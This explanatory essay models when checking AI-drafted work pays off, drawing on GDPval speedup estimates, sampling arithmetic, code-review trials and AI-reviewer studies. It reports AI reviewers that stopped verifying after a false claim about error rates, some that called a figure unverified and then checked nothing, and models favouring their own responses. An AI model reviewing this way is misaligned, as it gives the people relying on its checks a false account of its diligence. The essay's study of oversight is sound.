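A worker may lose less time to her own errors than her company does. Suppose an uncaught error takes 600 minutes of the company's time but only 60 of hers, in awkward emails and corrections. Checking then saves her time only if the error rate is above 5 / (60 − 10), or 10%. She will send off drafts with a 5% error rate unread, and the company will lose an average of 30 minutes per draft. With 9 minutes of checking, the total would have been about 14 minutes.

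Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, reach a similar conclusion with a more general model, in which workers may also delegate too much to AI, even when it raises the task's success rate. The model also predicts jumps in behaviour, where a worker who is only slightly worse at verifying than her colleague checks far less. If that is right, the same tool could improve one employee's work and damage another's, and the average effect would not describe either of them. This is a theoretical result, and the experiments on checking were not designed to detect such jumps.

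Workers also rarely know how often the AI makes errors on the task they are doing. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), says people can usually tell when they have finished writing something, but it is less obvious when to stop verifying. A company could help by auditing AI drafts and telling its staff how often each kind is wrong.

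### A test with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of his model on AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, checked short briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. Some briefs had one deliberately planted error. Claude could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking all nine figures took nine lookups. Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile whenever more than 4.5% of briefs had an error (27 / 600).

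When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose. In 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or everything, whereas the model of checking predicts a gradual increase. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three quarters of reviews. At 5%, it looked up every line in just over half of reviews, and from 10% upwards it did so in all of them.

In another part of the test, 30% of briefs contained an error, but the instructions gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer then let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. This supports the prediction that over-reliance makes work faster and worse. The test is less informative about the claim that better AI leaves the number of escaped errors unchanged, because nine lookups were enough to find every seeded error, and a person reading a long report can't search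 it so completely.

### How review limits the time saved on professional tasks

On larger pieces of work, checking can take hours. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI test, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own jobs. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared AI work with a human expert's, without labels showing which was which. The blinding was imperfect because the researchers removed model names from the files but left the style unchanged, and the model Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time.

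An expert took 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks, and a grader took 109 minutes to assess a model's deliverable. The researchers used these figures to estimate what would happen if an expert got a draft from GPT-5, reviewed it, and did the whole task herself if the draft wasn't good enough. They counted a draft as good enough if graders had preferred it to the human version, which happened 39% of the time. The average time is then

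4.5 (drafting) + 109 (review) + 0.61 × 404 (redoing) = 360 minutes

An expert who tries the AI once works an estimated 1.12 times as fast as without AI, saving 44 minutes. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the estimate rises to 1.39 times. With GPT-4o, an older model that won only 12.5% of comparisons, trying the AI once made the work slower.

When OpenAI announced the test, it said that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counts only the model's time. If an expert takes 404 minutes to do a task alone and 109 minutes to review each draft, even a model that answers instantly and never makes a mistake can make the work at most about 3.7 times as fast (404 / 109). With GPT-5's drafting time included, the limit is 3.6.

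The true speedup with GPT-5 could be well above 1.12, because most flawed drafts need repair rather than a redo. The review time is also a rough guide. Graders read at least two deliverables, which takes longer than reading one, but they could compare the draft with a finished human version, which an ordinary reviewer doesn't have. The researchers also left out the time companies already spend reviewing human work.

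Newer models do much better on the same test. In Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 poster on *GDPval*, the top model wins or ties about 74% of comparisons with experts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The tables of results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, don't include GDPval. If an expert accepts every draft that wins or ties, and drafting and review take as long as before, GPT-5.5 would make the work about 2.3 times as fast. The estimate for GPT-5 was 1.12 times, but it didn't count ties, which explains part of the increase. With GPT-5.5, review would take up 62% of the remaining time, compared with 30% with GPT-5. Further improvements in the model can save little more time unless review becomes faster.

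All these estimates assume that the expert notices every inadequate draft. When other experts rated the severity of GPT-5's losing deliverables, they marked roughly 3% as catastrophic, for example because of a wrong diagnosis. At most 61% of drafts lost, so fewer than 2% of all drafts were catastrophic. If reviewers missed one in five of those, fewer than 0.4% of tasks would end in a catastrophe. Against a saving of 44 minutes per task, the break-even cost of a catastrophe would be at least 200 hours of work. A badly formatted report will never cost that much, but a wrong diagnosis easily could. (The calculation assumes that experts working alone make no catastrophic errors, which is unfair to the AI.)

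### What a sample catches

A team that can't read everything may decide to read a sample. The share of outputs that go out with an error is then

error rate × (1 − share reviewed × detection rate)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs (5%) are wrong, and reviewers read a random tenth and detect 80% of the errors in it. The sample contains about five wrong outputs, and the reviewers find four. The other 46 go out, leaving 4.6% of outputs wrong. Reading everything would reduce this to 1%. These figures may be optimistic, because people often detect far fewer than 80% of errors. If reviewers detected only a third, as the physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages did, 3.3% of outputs would still be wrong after a full review.

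A random sample is much better at revealing that a problem exists. In the same example, reviewers have about a 98% chance of finding at least one error among the 100 outputs. If the error has a common cause, such as an outdated price list, fixing that cause may correct many outputs that nobody read. Rare errors are harder to detect. With an error rate of 0.5%, the reviewers would find an error only about a third of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.85%, the threshold at which checking is no longer worthwhile, takes about 350 audits in a row without an error, because n such audits put the upper limit on the error rate near 3/n.

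When output grows but reviewing time doesn't, more errors get through even if the AI's error rate stays the same. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that weekly requests to its most capable models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April and November 2026. Requests aren't finished documents, but suppose a team's output grew as much. One reviewer used to read all 100 documents the team produced each week. Five were wrong, and she missed one of them. Now the team produces 350, and she still has time to read only 100. Between 17 and 18 documents are wrong, she finds four, and 13 or 14 go out. For only one wrong document to go out each week, the AI's error rate would have to fall from 5% to below 0.4%.

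### Is review already falling behind?

The best evidence that AI adds to reviewers' work comes from Meta. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reads a reviewer's comment on a piece of code and drafts the requested change. In a randomized trial, reviews took over 5% longer with the tool on because reviewers had started checking the AI's drafts too. In a second trial, the researchers collapsed the drafts for reviewers but still showed them to the programmers who had to make the changes, and the slowdown disappeared.

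Five percent adds up at a company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day. Hiding the drafts from reviewers is sensible, since the programmer has to deal with the comment anyway. But the trials measured time, so they don't show whether more faults got through as a result.

Other evidence suggests that a lot of AI-written code is merged without review by a second person. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) counted 230 pull requests by AI agents that public software projects merged in May and early June. In 44.3% of them, GitHub recorded no human reviewer other than the author. The share with a reviewer ranged from 33% for Claude Code to 88% for Cursor. A developer may have read the agent's code on her own computer before merging it, which leaves no record, so the count doesn't show that nobody checked the code. It also doesn't show that AI is the reason for the missing reviews,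 because the data are observational and include no comparison group of human pull requests, many of which also go unreviewed in small projects. The Faros AI data on review times have a similar weakness.

Outside software, the evidence on workload comes mostly from surveys. Wilkins cites Stanford research on "workslop", AI-made reports and memos that look passable but create more work for the colleagues who receive them. Experiments miss this kind of extra work when they stop measuring time at handover. However, a survey can't show how much of the poor work people would have produced without AI, and respondents may blame AI for a colleague's carelessness. The article's headline claim that errors erase any productivity gains goes well beyond this evidence, and the experiment with court files is a counterexample.

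### Ways to organise the checking

The table compares five arrangements for the 1,000 outputs with 50 errors. It assumes a person needs ten minutes to read an output and finds 80% of the errors in what she reads. All the figures are invented to show how the arrangements work.

| What people read | Outputs read | Hours | Wrong outputs that go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 100 | 17 | 46 |
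| The riskiest fifth, which contains 80% of the errors | 200 | 33 | 18 |
| Whatever an AI reviewer flags (90% of wrong outputs and 20% of sound ones) | 235 | 39 | 14 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 167 | 10 |
| Everything, when errors take half as long to find | 1,000 | 83 | 10 |

Full review lets through the fewest errors and doesn't require anyone to guess where they are. It is the obvious choice when a single mistake could injure somebody. But extending review from the riskiest fifth of the output to all of it takes another 8,000 minutes and catches only eight more errors, or 1,000 minutes for each. If an escaped error wastes 600 minutes, the extra reviews take more time than they save. Full review can also turn into a formality. A manager who has to approve 200 documents a day may sign them all without reading them properly, and the company's records will still show that a person checked every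 one.

**Risk-based sampling** does much better than random sampling if the company knows which outputs are likely to be wrong or would do the most harm. For example, it could read every contract above a certain value but few routine emails. If it guesses wrong and the "riskiest" fifth contains no more errors than any other fifth, reviewers will find 8 of the 50 errors instead of 32, and the company won't notice because it never looks at the rest. Adding a small random sample of the outputs that seem safe would catch few errors, but it would show whether the guess was right.

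**Making outputs easier to check** is the only one of these changes that can both save time and reduce errors. An AI assistant might link each figure in a report to the page it came from, or supply tests with its code. In the study of court files, links to sources plausibly explain why students caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support. In the study, 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed its checks, and sometimes contained a defect that the checks didn't catch. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling confident. They missed them because they ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, or because they misread evidence of it.

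The experiment also shows a weakness of this approach, since the silent defects had passed automated checks. A passed check may reassure people who would otherwise have read the code. Tests and links can also miss omissions and unforeseen errors. The experiment didn't test whether links to sources help, since a failed check shows people outright that something is wrong. Building links and tests also takes effort, which may not be worthwhile for work a company does only once.

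**AI reviewers** can read everything and don't get tired. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) describe how their company, Anoki, uses them to check AI-generated video advertisements. AI models flag possible problems, such as a suitcase with a wheel in the wrong place, and a person accepts or rejects each flag. On the same 60 advertisements, reviewers who saw the flags marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes, compared with 26% for reviewers who didn't. Reviews took 4.1 minutes with flags and 2.9 without. The extra time doesn't explain the difference, because even the longer reviews without flags found far fewer problems.

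One reviewer checked the same advertisements with and without flags, two weeks apart. Without flags, the reviewer marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes in the first third of the advertisements but 12% in the last third, and the typical review shortened from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With flags, that share stayed between 50% and 61%. This is consistent with attention fading when nothing prompts it, but the data come from only one person.

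Some of the additional marks were probably mistakes. Reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's flags about the product in ordinary use, but only 46% of such flags were right on a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing the AI's findings. The advertisements in ordinary use may have had more defects, which would make more of the flags correct, and the researchers say they can't tell how much of the acceptance came from trusting the AI too much. They also did not randomize who saw the flags. With a stricter setting, 71% of the AI's flags would have been right, but it would have caught only 15 of 29 defective scenes.

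Letting an AI reviewer decide what people may skip is riskier than letting it point out problems. Human reviewers found problems with the script in 88 reviews, and in 60 of those the AI had found none. If the company had asked about the script only when the AI flagged a problem, it would not have asked in those 60 reviews. The company therefore asks reviewers every question about every advertisement, which gives up much of the time that AI reviewers could save.

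An AI reviewer may also miss the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the draft. Patwardhan and colleagues note that models often favour their own responses. If the AI reviewer in the table flagged only half of the wrong outputs instead of 90%, 30 errors would go out instead of 14. A false statement about the drafter's record was also enough to make the reviewers that Lijo tested stop checking. Telling them to treat the record as unverified didn't solve this. In 26 of 40 reviews with that instruction, the model described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

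A company can test its AI reviewer by planting errors in some drafts and having people read a random sample of the drafts the reviewer passes. These checks take some human time, but without them nobody can tell whether a draft passed because it was sound or because the AI writer and the AI reviewer missed the same mistake.
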